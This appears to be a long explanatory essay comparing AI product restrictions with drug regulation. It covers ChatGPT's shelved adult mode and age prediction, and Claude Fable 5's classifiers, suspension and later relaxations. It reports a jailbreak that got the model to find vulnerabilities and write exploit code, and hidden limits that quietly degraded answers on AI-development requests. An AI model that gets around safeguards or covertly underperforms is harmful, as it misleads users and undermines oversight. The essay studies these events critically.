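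## ChatGPT's planned adult mode and its age check

OpenAI didn't need a regulator's approval to let ChatGPT write erotica for adults, whereas Merck and HRA Pharma had to persuade a regulator before they could sell their drugs over the counter. OpenAI announced the change in October 2025, delayed it twice and shelved it in March 2026. Because the feature never launched, nobody knows how it would have affected users. But OpenAI published evidence for relaxing its restrictions and built an age check that was supposed to keep children out.

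### A ban from 2021 and a promise to lift it

In a New York Times essay reprinted in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, Steven Adler, who led OpenAI's product safety team in 2021, explains why OpenAI banned erotic uses of its models. The ban followed an analysis of one customer's text-based role-playing game, which ran on those models. More than 30 percent of players' conversations were openly sexual. Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI had introduced the sexual content. Adler writes that the team was worried about how intensely some users became attached to chatbots, a risk it had no good tools to manage, rather than about erotica as such.

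By February 2025, OpenAI had changed its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, to permit written erotica in appropriate contexts (Nolan, *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, 2025). On 14 October, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users*, 2025). He said erotica for "verified adults" would follow in December.

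OpenAI had added those restrictions in response to worries that ChatGPT was worsening some users' mental health. Altman conceded that they had made the chatbot less enjoyable for many people with no such problems, Sherwood News reported. The same day, OpenAI named an eight-member council of experts to advise it on wellbeing.

### What OpenAI published, and what Adler asked for

OpenAI published its main evidence 13 days later in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It covered a 3 October update to ChatGPT's default model, so Altman may well have seen the results before he posted. For each of three topics, OpenAI ran the old and new models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations and used another AI model to grade the responses. Clinicians separately compared about 1,800 responses from the new model and GPT-4o, an older model.

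| Topic | Acceptable responses, August model | Acceptable responses, October model | Fall in undesired responses compared with GPT-4o, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The automated scores probably exaggerate the improvement. OpenAI built these tests around cases its existing models were handling badly, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). They therefore include many of the old model's mistakes but few cases that the old model got right and the new one might get wrong. The clinicians' ratings are better evidence, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

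OpenAI also estimated that unsatisfactory responses in real conversations had fallen by 65 percent for the first two topics and by about 80 percent for emotional reliance. It did not say how common they had been before. A 65 percent fall from 100 unsatisfactory responses per 1,000 would leave 35, while the same fall from 10 per 1,000 would leave 3.5.

All these figures describe what ChatGPT wrote, not what happened to the people who read it. They also come from a product that still restricted erotica, so, like a drug's safety record under prescription, they may not show what would happen once the restriction is lifted. OpenAI had trained the October model to respond to signs of attachment by encouraging real-world relationships. Someone in an erotic role play wants the chatbot to act as a lover, so good scores on the existing tests might not carry over to that use.

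Adler was not satisfied and wrote that if OpenAI had good reason to think it was ready, "it should show its work", according to Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users*. OpenAI had estimated that 0.15 percent of users in a given week, or 150,000 per 100 million, showed signs of suicidal planning, and that another 0.15 percent, with some overlap, showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT. Adler called publishing these estimates a "great first step" but complained that OpenAI gave no rates for earlier months, so nobody could tell whether things were improving. He wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter.

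This was a modest request, but a trend would be hard to interpret. OpenAI warned that its methods would change and that later figures might not be comparable with earlier ones. It could address this by also running each new method on a sample of older conversations, much as it ran its new tests on the August model.

### The case for treating adults as adults

Altman defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". He compared adult mode to R-rated films, which adults may watch and children may not (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The comparison is partly persuasive, since adults can buy an erotic novel without anyone asking about their mental health. OpenAI also estimates that more than 99 percent of users show no sign of heightened attachment in a given week. People who want erotic conversations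 may differ from the average user, but that does not mean most of them are at risk.

Refusing to provide erotica to adults also does not stop them from getting it elsewhere. Elon Musk's xAI already offered a sexualised companion through its chatbot Grok, and 404 Media reported that people role-play erotic scenarios with other companies' chatbots whether or not the terms of use allow it. The FDA approved Opill partly by comparing it with what women would otherwise use. OpenAI could similarly have argued that adults would be safer with ChatGPT than with the alternatives. That seems plausible when the alternative is Grok, which produced illegal sexual images of children when users asked for them, but showing it would take evidence about how people fare on each service.

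Amanda Askell, who works on the philosophical side of alignment at Anthropic, a competing developer, posted that people often conflate AI erotica with AI romantic relationships. Asking for an erotic short story is very different from wanting ChatGPT to play the same partner every night for months, and Adler's worry about attachment applies mostly to the second. OpenAI could therefore have allowed stories first and waited for better evidence on role play.

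The investor Mark Cuban doubted that any age gate would work well enough. He also worried about young adults, who would pass even a perfect age check. "We just don't know yet how addictive LLMs can be", he wrote, referring to the large language models behind chatbots.

### Two delays and an indefinite hold

OpenAI missed the December date and moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026. In January it briefed its wellbeing council, whose members unanimously objected, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, a summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot, warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI had already told the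 council that it meant to go ahead. The public learned of the objection from a newspaper rather than through a public vote like those held by the FDA's advisers.

In early March OpenAI delayed the feature again, citing higher priorities, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT has delayed the roll out of its adult mode again*. The company said the feature was still coming. On 26 March it confirmed the plan was on hold indefinitely, according to The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026).

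By then, OpenAI's engineers had struggled to get explicit material from models trained to avoid it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). When they added sexual content to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. Some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The age check was also making too many mistakes.

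OpenAI may have made the right decision, but there were so many reasons for it that outsiders cannot tell which problem the company would have to solve before trying again. OpenAI might have launched a more profitable feature on the same evidence.

### How ChatGPT guesses a user's age

AstraZeneca's statin questionnaire relied on facts people typed in, while ChatGPT's age prediction infers a user's age from behaviour. OpenAI began rolling out the system on 20 January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), it considers how long an account has existed, when its user is typically active, how use changes over time, and the age the user has stated. OpenAI's help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a person talks about.

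When the age prediction is uncertain, the system gives the user the under-18 version. An adult can appeal through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and passes OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Predictions can change, so an adult may be moved to the under-18 version after months of using the ordinary one. OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has proved it.

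With age prediction, a 14-year-old cannot get through just by typing a false birth date, as they could if ChatGPT only asked for their age. But a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old may well use ChatGPT at the same hours and ask about the same things. The cautious default applies only when the system's estimate is uncertain, so it does not protect a minor whom the system classifies as an adult with high confidence.

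Such errors would matter much more if prediction alone unlocks the adult features. Altman had promised erotica to "verified adults", which suggests an identity check for everyone, but The Next Web reported that OpenAI was relying on prediction instead of hard identity checks.

### How many minors might have got through

The press reported two error rates for the age check, which may not measure the same thing. The Wall Street Journal reported that the system classed about 12 percent of minors as adults. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* adds that this was the rate "at one point". It also reports OpenAI's reply that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof. The Next Web gives an error rate of about 10 percent. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove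 the tech revolution* (2026) puts it above 10 percent but doesn't specify whether minors were classed as adults or adults as minors.

Two age-check systems can have the same overall error rate but admit very different numbers of minors. If 100 of 1,000 users are minors, a system that wrongly admits 12 minors and wrongly restricts 88 adults has an error rate of 10 percent. A system that wrongly admits 60 minors and wrongly restricts 40 adults has the same error rate, but it admits five times as many minors.

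The Journal put the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at roughly 100 million a week. At the 12 percent rate, the system would treat this many of them as adults:

0.12 × 100,000,000 = 12,000,000

That is an upper bound on how many minors would have had erotic conversations in a week. Teenagers who give their true age get the under-18 version whatever the system predicts. Many others would never ask for erotica, and an identity check would have stopped some who did. As a hypothetical example, if half of minors gave their true age and one in five of those the system misjudged asked for erotica, the figure would still be 1.2 million children.

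The bound also holds only if the 12 percent rate stays the same. OpenAI might have improved the system before launch, but adult mode would have given teenagers a new reason to fool it, and some would have used a parent's account.

### Wrongly restricted adults and wrongly admitted minors

OpenAI could admit fewer minors by requiring more certainty before the system treats anyone as an adult, but the system would then restrict more adults. Suppose the system scores each account by how young its user seems, and the scores for minors and for adults each follow a bell curve of the same width. Suppose also that there are 100 million minors and 900 million adults, and that the loosest setting considered here restricts 10 percent of the adults. Only the 12 percent and the 100 million come from press reports.

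| Minors wrongly admitted | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|
| 12% (12 million) | 10% (90 million) |
| 5% (5 million) | 21% (about 190 million) |
| 1% (1 million) | 45% (about 400 million) |

Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, OpenAI needs better information about each user, such as an identity document.

The formula from the contraceptive and naloxone cases can help choose a threshold. The system should treat a user as an adult when the probability that they are one exceeds H / (H + B), where H is now the harm of admitting a minor and B the benefit of admitting an adult. If H is nine times B, the threshold is again 90 percent. An easy appeal reduces the harm of mistaking an adult for a minor. If it removes two-thirds of that harm, the threshold rises to about 96 percent, so a developer with a quick and trustworthy appeal can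 justify a stricter default.

But some adults don't want to appeal. Soon after the rollout, TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that adults were getting stuck in the teen version and felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. They would probably object more strongly to proving their age to unlock erotica.

### The age check without the adult mode

OpenAI kept the age check after it shelved the adult mode. In August 2026 it launched ChatGPT for Teens, which automatically applies to users who give an age of 13 to 17 or whom the system judges to be under 18. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the chatbot should not use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported in September that the adult mode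 still had no launch date and that ChatGPT continued to restrict erotic content for adults.

Common Sense Media, an American child safety group, then tested whether the age check could detect a child. Fowler (2026) reports in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that the group's testers sent about 1,000 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They wrote about starting puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually stated several times that they were 13. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even though one of its replies began "At 13".

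The test cannot establish an error rate, and a week may be too short for a system that relies partly on long-term patterns. Still, a user's repeated statement that they are 13 is about the clearest evidence of age such a system could receive.

The content limits worked better, since ChatGPT refused sexual role play once accounts were in the teen version. But when the group's clinical reviewers thought a response should include a crisis resource, ChatGPT named a hotline only 23 percent of the time after the launch, down from 33 percent before it. Adler had asked OpenAI for this kind of comparison over time.

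The group rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for children (also reported by Bonifacic, 2026, in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). It wants OpenAI to limit ChatGPT to adults until the company can show that its protections work. An adults-only ChatGPT would need a reliable age check even more than the current version does.

### The research OpenAI said it would do first

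When OpenAI shelved the adult mode, it said it wanted to study the long-term effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before making any product decision. It noted there was no empirical evidence on those effects yet, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode “indefinitely”*. There was none in October either, when Altman said OpenAI could relax its restrictions safely.

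When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, it described research that tested how models respond to under-18s in difficult conversations. The research did not follow adults over months or years of using explicit chats.

Studying people who already use erotic chatbots elsewhere would be quick but hard to interpret, since lonely people may be more likely to seek them out. A better design would recruit adults who want the feature and have proved their age, give it to a random half of them, and compare the two groups several months later. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 percent of users with heightened attachment gives a rough idea of the size required. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a change from rate p₁ to rate p₂, each group needs about

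n = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. To detect a doubling from 0.15 to 0.30 percent, that comes to about 16,000 in each group. Volunteers for an erotic chatbot would probably show attachment more often than average, in which case fewer would do. ChatGPT has more than enough users for such a trial, but half the volunteers would have to face the risk it was measuring, so OpenAI would need to decide beforehand what result would make it stop.

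## Claude Fable 5: launch, suspension and narrower blocking in 2026

OpenAI kept its ban on erotica while it tried to build a reliable age check. Anthropic, by contrast, released Claude Fable 5 to the public with broad blocks and said it would narrow them later. It believed the model could help people develop biological weapons or break into computer systems, so it blocked nearly all biology questions and a wide range of security questions. Over the next two months, a government order took the model offline for 19 days, Anthropic tightened the security block to restore access, and it then loosened the biology block considerably.

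### What Anthropic blocked at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to a small number of approved organisations with fewer safeguards. The main difference is a set of safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's launch announcement, they screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train competing models on Fable 5's answers. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice, which Anthropic calls a fallback.

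Wrongly blocking a question does less harm if another model answers it than if it is refused. A 16-year-old who asked for Plan B without a prescription in 2010 left the pharmacy with nothing, while a student who asked Fable 5 about photosynthesis still got an answer from what had been Anthropic's best public model until that day.

Anthropic said the classifiers fired in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average. That average doesn't show which users were most affected. If 4 percent of sessions were about biology, and all of them triggered a fallback and no others did, the average would be 4 percent even though biology users never got the new model.

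Soon after launch, an individual tester, seconds0, tried 120 harmless academic multiple-choice questions on Fable 5. The classifier blocked 43 of them (36 percent), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifier blocked every high-school biology question and 73 percent of those on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. The overall rate depends on which subjects the tester included, and the gap between high-school biology and virology may be due to chance because there were so few questions per subject. Still, the pattern fits Anthropic's statement that it had blocked almost everything in biology.

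### Why Anthropic chose such a wide margin

Anthropic had for some time blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that approach because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become much better at scientific work. In one test, Mythos-class models outperformed specialised software at predicting how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

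Harmless and harmful biology also overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that came out of research on toxic components of snake venom. A classifier often can't determine a person's purpose from the request alone.

Because of this uncertainty, Anthropic blocks requests that could be either harmful or legitimate, plus a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. The margin catches some harmful requests that look innocent. It also limits the damage when somebody tricks the classifier, because a small trick may only get them answers that are probably harmless. For security requests, Anthropic made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

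Anthropic defended the wide block on the grounds that the alternative would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The blogger thezvi made a similar argument in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought users who complained that 5 percent of the time they were sent back to Opus were comparing Fable 5 with a product nobody was offering, since the practical alternative was to use Opus all the time.

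This is a persuasive reason to launch, because nobody lost access to Opus. But it doesn't help much in deciding how broad the block should be or how long it should last. It would justify almost any block, since even a model that answered only questions about poetry would add something to what people already had.

Anthropic also launched Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on requests about AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that AI researchers and developers accused the company of "secret sabotage". Within days, Anthropic promised to make the limits visible. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. It called its choice to hide the limits "the wrong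 tradeoff".

There is a tradeoff, but hidden limits make it harder to narrow restrictions later. People who do not know they have been blocked cannot report a mistake, and those reports are some of the best evidence of which restrictions to narrow.

### The order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order required the company to cut off foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

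The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's security safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #76* attributes the order to national security concerns about the models' cybersecurity abilities.

The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic had justified the release by the strength of its safeguards, and somebody had got past one of them within days. Officials may not have known at first how much else the bypass could unlock. Users lose something during a pause, but the government can end it, whereas nobody can undo a serious attack on a hospital or a bank.

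The form of the order is harder to defend. Nationality is a poor predictor of who will misuse a model. Under the order, an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5, but a German hospital's security team could not. The problem concerned one kind of security request, yet people lost the model for everything else too, even though the large majority of sessions had never triggered a classifier.

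Anthropic worked with the government on a new classifier, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Users regained access to Fable 5 the next day. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases, a figure that *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also gives.

That figure measures performance against one known technique, so it says little about techniques nobody has reported yet. Even for the known one, persistence could matter. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be

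1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The risk is probably much lower than this suggests. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the model might give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Someone who sets off a classifier 99 times is also fairly easy to notice.

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic says CAISI agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, that assessment does not explain why the government accepted the model on 30 June but not on 12 June. A more useful account would include what CAISI tried, how often it succeeded, and what result would have kept the model offline.

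The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but did not say how many more.

### Conditions for the return, and calls for a standard process

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". According to the Center for AI Safety, Lutnick reportedly wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, notify the government of malicious activity, and collaborate on future releases. These terms resemble the safety studies and training that the MHRA can require when it moves a medicine to pharmacy sale, although Anthropic and the government agreed to them after the model had been put on sale and withdrawn.

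In late June, the government also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of its GPT-5.6 models. OpenAI complied, but said it did not think this kind of process should become the long-term default. Both companies wanted a repeatable procedure, and Anthropic wanted governments and developers to judge bypasses by a common standard.

CNAS (2026), a national security think tank, notes that skilled testers now find bypasses for AI safeguards quickly. In April, the UK's AI Security Institute took six hours to find one for GPT-5.5 that worked across a wide range of harmful requests. The institute got past Fable 5's safeguards within hours in single exchanges and within days in longer tasks. If a bypass were enough to withdraw a model, hardly any strong model would stay available, so a workable rule has to depend on what the bypass lets an attacker do.

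### Whether other models could already do it

Anthropic argued that this bypass gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, less capable models including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it named, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw.

If those results are right, taking Fable 5 offline did not keep anyone from doing what the Amazon researchers had done. The repair may not have either, because a request that the new classifier blocks goes to Opus 4.8, which could find the same flaws unless its own safeguards stop it.

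It makes sense to ask what people would use otherwise, as the FDA did when it compared Opill with condoms. A block is hard to justify if it hinders legitimate users without keeping anything from attackers.

But the tests covered only the tasks in Amazon's report. A technique that gets past a safeguard shows that the safeguard is faulty, even if the output is of little value. It matters more whether the same technique could have unlocked the abilities that only Mythos-class models have. Anthropic said the technique had not exposed any such abilities, but did not describe how it had established this. Matching another model on a handful of flaws also does not show that a model can find flaws as reliably or as cheaply across thousands of programs.

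The comparison can also weaken over time. Five of the eight models Anthropic named were its own, so its earlier releases helped make the new one look harmless. If each developer allows whatever its competitors already allow, each step can add little risk while the total keeps growing. Comparing Opill with condoms didn't raise this concern, because condoms were on sale long before Opill and HRA Pharma hadn't lowered the standard by selling them. An AI developer that relies on this argument should also compare its new model with a fixed baseline, such as the tools available a year earlier.

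### A proposed scale for bypasses

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating how serious a bypass, or jailbreak, is. It was developing the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Four criteria determine a jailbreak's level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

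| Criterion | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools |
| Breadth | How many different attack tasks it works on |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the bypass into a working attack |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique |

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. But if the capability gain is zero, they stop scoring and rate the bypass CJS-0.

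Anthropic illustrates this rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that led a model to find the flaw at that time, when no other tool could, would have scored high on capability gain. The same bypass would score zero today because every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same output would no longer help an attacker.

If Anthropic is right about what other models could do, the Amazon finding would presumably be CJS-0 as well. Like the argument about other models, the rule keeps developers from treating trivial findings as emergencies, but it could also lead them to dismiss the first sign of a serious vulnerability. Reviewers can use their discretion to guard against this, for instance when a bypass could be combined with other known ones.

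An agreed scale might have shortened the June suspension, since Anthropic and the government could have argued about a score instead of whether any bypass was acceptable. But a reversal plan also requires developers and governments to settle what happens at each level. For the worst bypasses, Anthropic said it would start deploying "preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirmed the severity, which does not commit it to withdrawing the model.

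### The biology relaxation of 7 August

Five weeks after Fable 5 came back, Anthropic narrowed the biology block. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail. It asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules, and retrained the classifier. In testing, the update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent across the company's products.

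Most of the benefit went to people with everyday questions, who could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms or a biology course. Doctors and nurses could also get more help with clinical work. Constantin (2026) also reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. Those requests now went to Opus 5, a newer fallback model. Professional researchers still could not use Fable 5 for most of their work, and Anthropic told them to expect a separate access route that required vetting.

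The 85 percent reduction in fallbacks shows how much users gained but not how much risk the change added. Suppose the old classifier caused 1,000 fallbacks, 10 of them for harmful requests, and the new one causes 150. The reduction is 85 percent whether those 150 include all ten harmful requests or none. Anthropic said it had verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" for harmful content and for research that could serve good or bad ends, but it did not report how often the classifier misses harmful requests.

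On 30 June, Anthropic reported how often the new security classifier stopped the known bypass but not how many more harmless requests it blocked. In August, it reported the drop in fallbacks but not how many harmful requests the classifier missed. Each time, Anthropic published a figure for the kind of error it had just reduced. The FDA guards against this in self-selection studies by making companies choose their measure in advance.

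Fewer fallbacks can come from a looser threshold, from a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or from both. Anthropic said that its classifier had improved, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving so that the model answers more requests. The table below uses a simplified example to show why the cause matters. It assumes that the classifier scores each request by how dangerous it looks, and that the scores of harmless and harmful requests follow two bell curves of the same width. The centres of the curves are three standard deviations apart in the first two rows and five apart in the last. All the numbers except the 85 percent reduction are invented.

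| Classifier | Harmless biology requests blocked | Harmful biology requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Wide block at launch | 90% | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Same classifier with a looser threshold | 13.5% | About 1 in 35 |
| Better classifier with a looser threshold | 13.5% | About 1 in 20,000 |

Users would notice no difference between the classifiers in the last two rows, although one lets through roughly 600 times as many harmful requests as the other. The better one still misses about five times as many as the launch version did, so relaxing restrictions can add risk even when the classifier becomes more accurate.

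### Later reports on harmful requests missed

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report came out a week after the relaxation but covers the company's models only up to 15 July, so it could not evaluate the new classifier.

Anthropic did disclose a different kind of failure. Its biology classifiers had been off for contractors' traffic for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A developer therefore has to measure how much of its traffic a classifier covers, as well as how well the classifier performs. Anthropic deserves some credit for the disclosure, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, thanked the company for revealing alarming information that it had no obligation to publish.

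Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor it released on 1 September, includes the kind of cybersecurity figure that was missing in August. System cards are long safety reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic ran the classifiers on examples of harmful security requests and measured the share they caught. Fable 5.1's classifiers caught 100% in this test.

The card has no matching section for biology. It describes at length what the underlying model can do in biology, including tests in which experts rated how much it helped them. It also reports how the model handled harmful conversations about biological weapons, but Anthropic ran those tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, so they measure the model's trained refusals and not the classifier.

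The closest thing to published evidence on harmful biology requests that the classifiers miss is an October note from Anthropic. It reported that the company's automated system for attacking several generations of its biological weapons classifiers had matched or beaten the best human submissions to its bug bounties. Such attacks are useful for finding weaknesses, but the result doesn't measure how often the classifiers miss harmful requests.

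Anthropic might worry that publishing a miss rate would encourage attackers. That seems a weak reason, since a single percentage does not tell anyone how to get through, and the company published the equivalent for cybersecurity. A good biology figure would still need a large test. If a classifier catches all of n harmful examples, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for its miss rate is about

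3 / n

A perfect score on 300 examples is consistent with a true miss rate as high as 1 percent, and it takes a perfect score on about 3,000 to lower that limit to 0.1 percent. The examples would also have to include requests from people trying to disguise what they want, because those requests matter most.

The broadcaster WDBO reported in September that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic had detected unnamed actors trying to use its models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

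### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic relaxed the security block too. Any user could have the new model look for vulnerabilities in source code, the human-readable text of a program. Requests to write exploits or find flaws in compiled programs still went to an Opus model. Attackers often have to work with compiled programs because they lack the source code. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* told programmers to expect about 60 percent fewer interventions per session from the security classifiers.

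Less than three months earlier, the government had taken Fable 5 offline because a bypass let the model identify vulnerabilities. Now a stronger model could do much of that work without a bypass. This suggests that the original restriction covered a good deal of low-risk work, as Anthropic had said in June. It does not show that the June order was a mistake, since Anthropic had used the time to improve its classifiers and other models had kept advancing.

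Anthropic also described the change as a 60 percent drop in false positives, and said this was partly because the model was now allowed to search for vulnerabilities. So part of the drop came from changing the rules about what to block, rather than from fewer mistakes under the old rules. HRA Pharma's self-selection score for Opill was likewise higher partly because of how the company counted wrong answers. A developer can separate the effect of new rules from that of fewer mistakes by scoring the old and new classifiers against both sets of rules.

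Fable 5.1 kept the August biology safeguards even though the underlying model was somewhat more capable. Anthropic judged that the model still fell short of the next risk level in the company's policy. But in security, Anthropic responded to greater capability with a wider safety margin. The same miss rate becomes more dangerous as a model improves, because each answer that gets through is more useful to the person who receives it. Testing the classifier with one model is therefore not enough to justify the same setting for its successor.

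When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, five months after the first launch, professional biology work still depended on vetting. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the company kept strong safeguards in security and biology and expanded its programmes for vetted users. The product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, says flagged security requests usually go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, but it gives no error rates.

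### Restricting widely and narrowing later

The wide biology block was a fairly small inconvenience for ordinary users in exchange for early access. It lasted 59 days, but Fable 5 was offline for 19 of them, so the block affected users for about 40 days, and they could use Opus throughout. For more than a decade, prescription rules kept some people who wanted Plan B from getting it. The restrictions on Fable have been harder on life sciences researchers, because its advantage over Opus matters most in the work Anthropic still blocks.

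A developer can also learn a lot about false positives from a wide block, because every fallback leaves a record and users report the ones that make no sense. The developer learns much less about harmful requests that get through, since those look like ordinary traffic. A clean record under a nearly total block is also poor evidence that a narrower one would be safe, just as a drug's record under prescription is poor evidence that it would be safe over the counter.

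Anthropic could get better evidence from the requests it has already blocked. At launch it required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days. Before narrowing a classifier, it could run the new version on those stored requests, pick out the ones that the old version blocked and the new one would allow, and have experts read a random sample. If they read 3,000 and found nothing harmful, the share of harmful requests in that group would probably be below one in a thousand. Anthropic could publish that result without revealing any of the requests. The sample would not include requests from people who had stayed away because they expected a block, so Anthropic would need to repeat the review after the change.

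Anthropic said that the stored traffic would also help detect attacks spread over many requests, which a classifier that checks one exchange at a time can miss. But from September the company let eligible customers use Fable 5.1 without any storage until a new system was ready that would let them keep the data themselves. Although businesses had good privacy reasons to want this, it meant that Anthropic was loosening the security block and giving up part of its record of what happened next at about the same time.

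The June shutdown showed how fast a developer can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic cut off every user on the day of the order, whereas the MHRA took three years after the manufacturers' warning to restrict domperidone. Much of the difference came from the US government's decision not to wait for evidence that anyone had been harmed, rather than from the technology. The government also acted on a warning that was unusually easy to recognise, a written report from researchers at a large company.

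If the biology block failed, there might be no such report, because someone who got dangerous help would have every reason to keep quiet. Anthropic could restore the wide block within hours of finding out, but it could not take back the answer. In August the company did not say what finding would make it restore the wide block.

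## Vetted access for security and biology professionals

Fable 5's blocks affected professionals most, because their ordinary work can look like an attack. A request to find vulnerabilities in software reads the same whether the sender wants to repair the software or break into it. OpenAI used this example in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), when it launched a programme in February that checks the user as well as the request.

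Vetted access falls between blocking a capability for everyone and releasing it to the public, much as pharmacy-only sale falls between prescription and open shelves. But a pharmacist supervises each sale and usually doesn't work for the drug's manufacturer, while an AI developer typically vets each person once and decides who can use its own model.

OpenAI moved closer to the pharmacy model in June 2026. According to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model*, it began letting approved security companies use a less restricted model in the services they sell. Customers get the results but not access to the model. OpenAI says the safeguards depend on the job and can include agreed limits on what to test, logging and human oversight. A small hospital with no security staff could get help this way without qualifying for access to the model.

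### OpenAI's two tiers

Trusted Access for Cyber is now part of a product called Daybreak. In August, OpenAI divided it into two tiers (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Red is for more aggressive work, such as attacking a system with its owner's permission to test its defences.

Individuals can apply only for Blue. They must be at least 18, have an eligible paid plan and register a physical security key, a small device needed to log in, and then go through an identity check. Organisations may have to describe their security capabilities and the work they want to do. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Once it approves an organisation, an administrator chooses which staff or projects get access.

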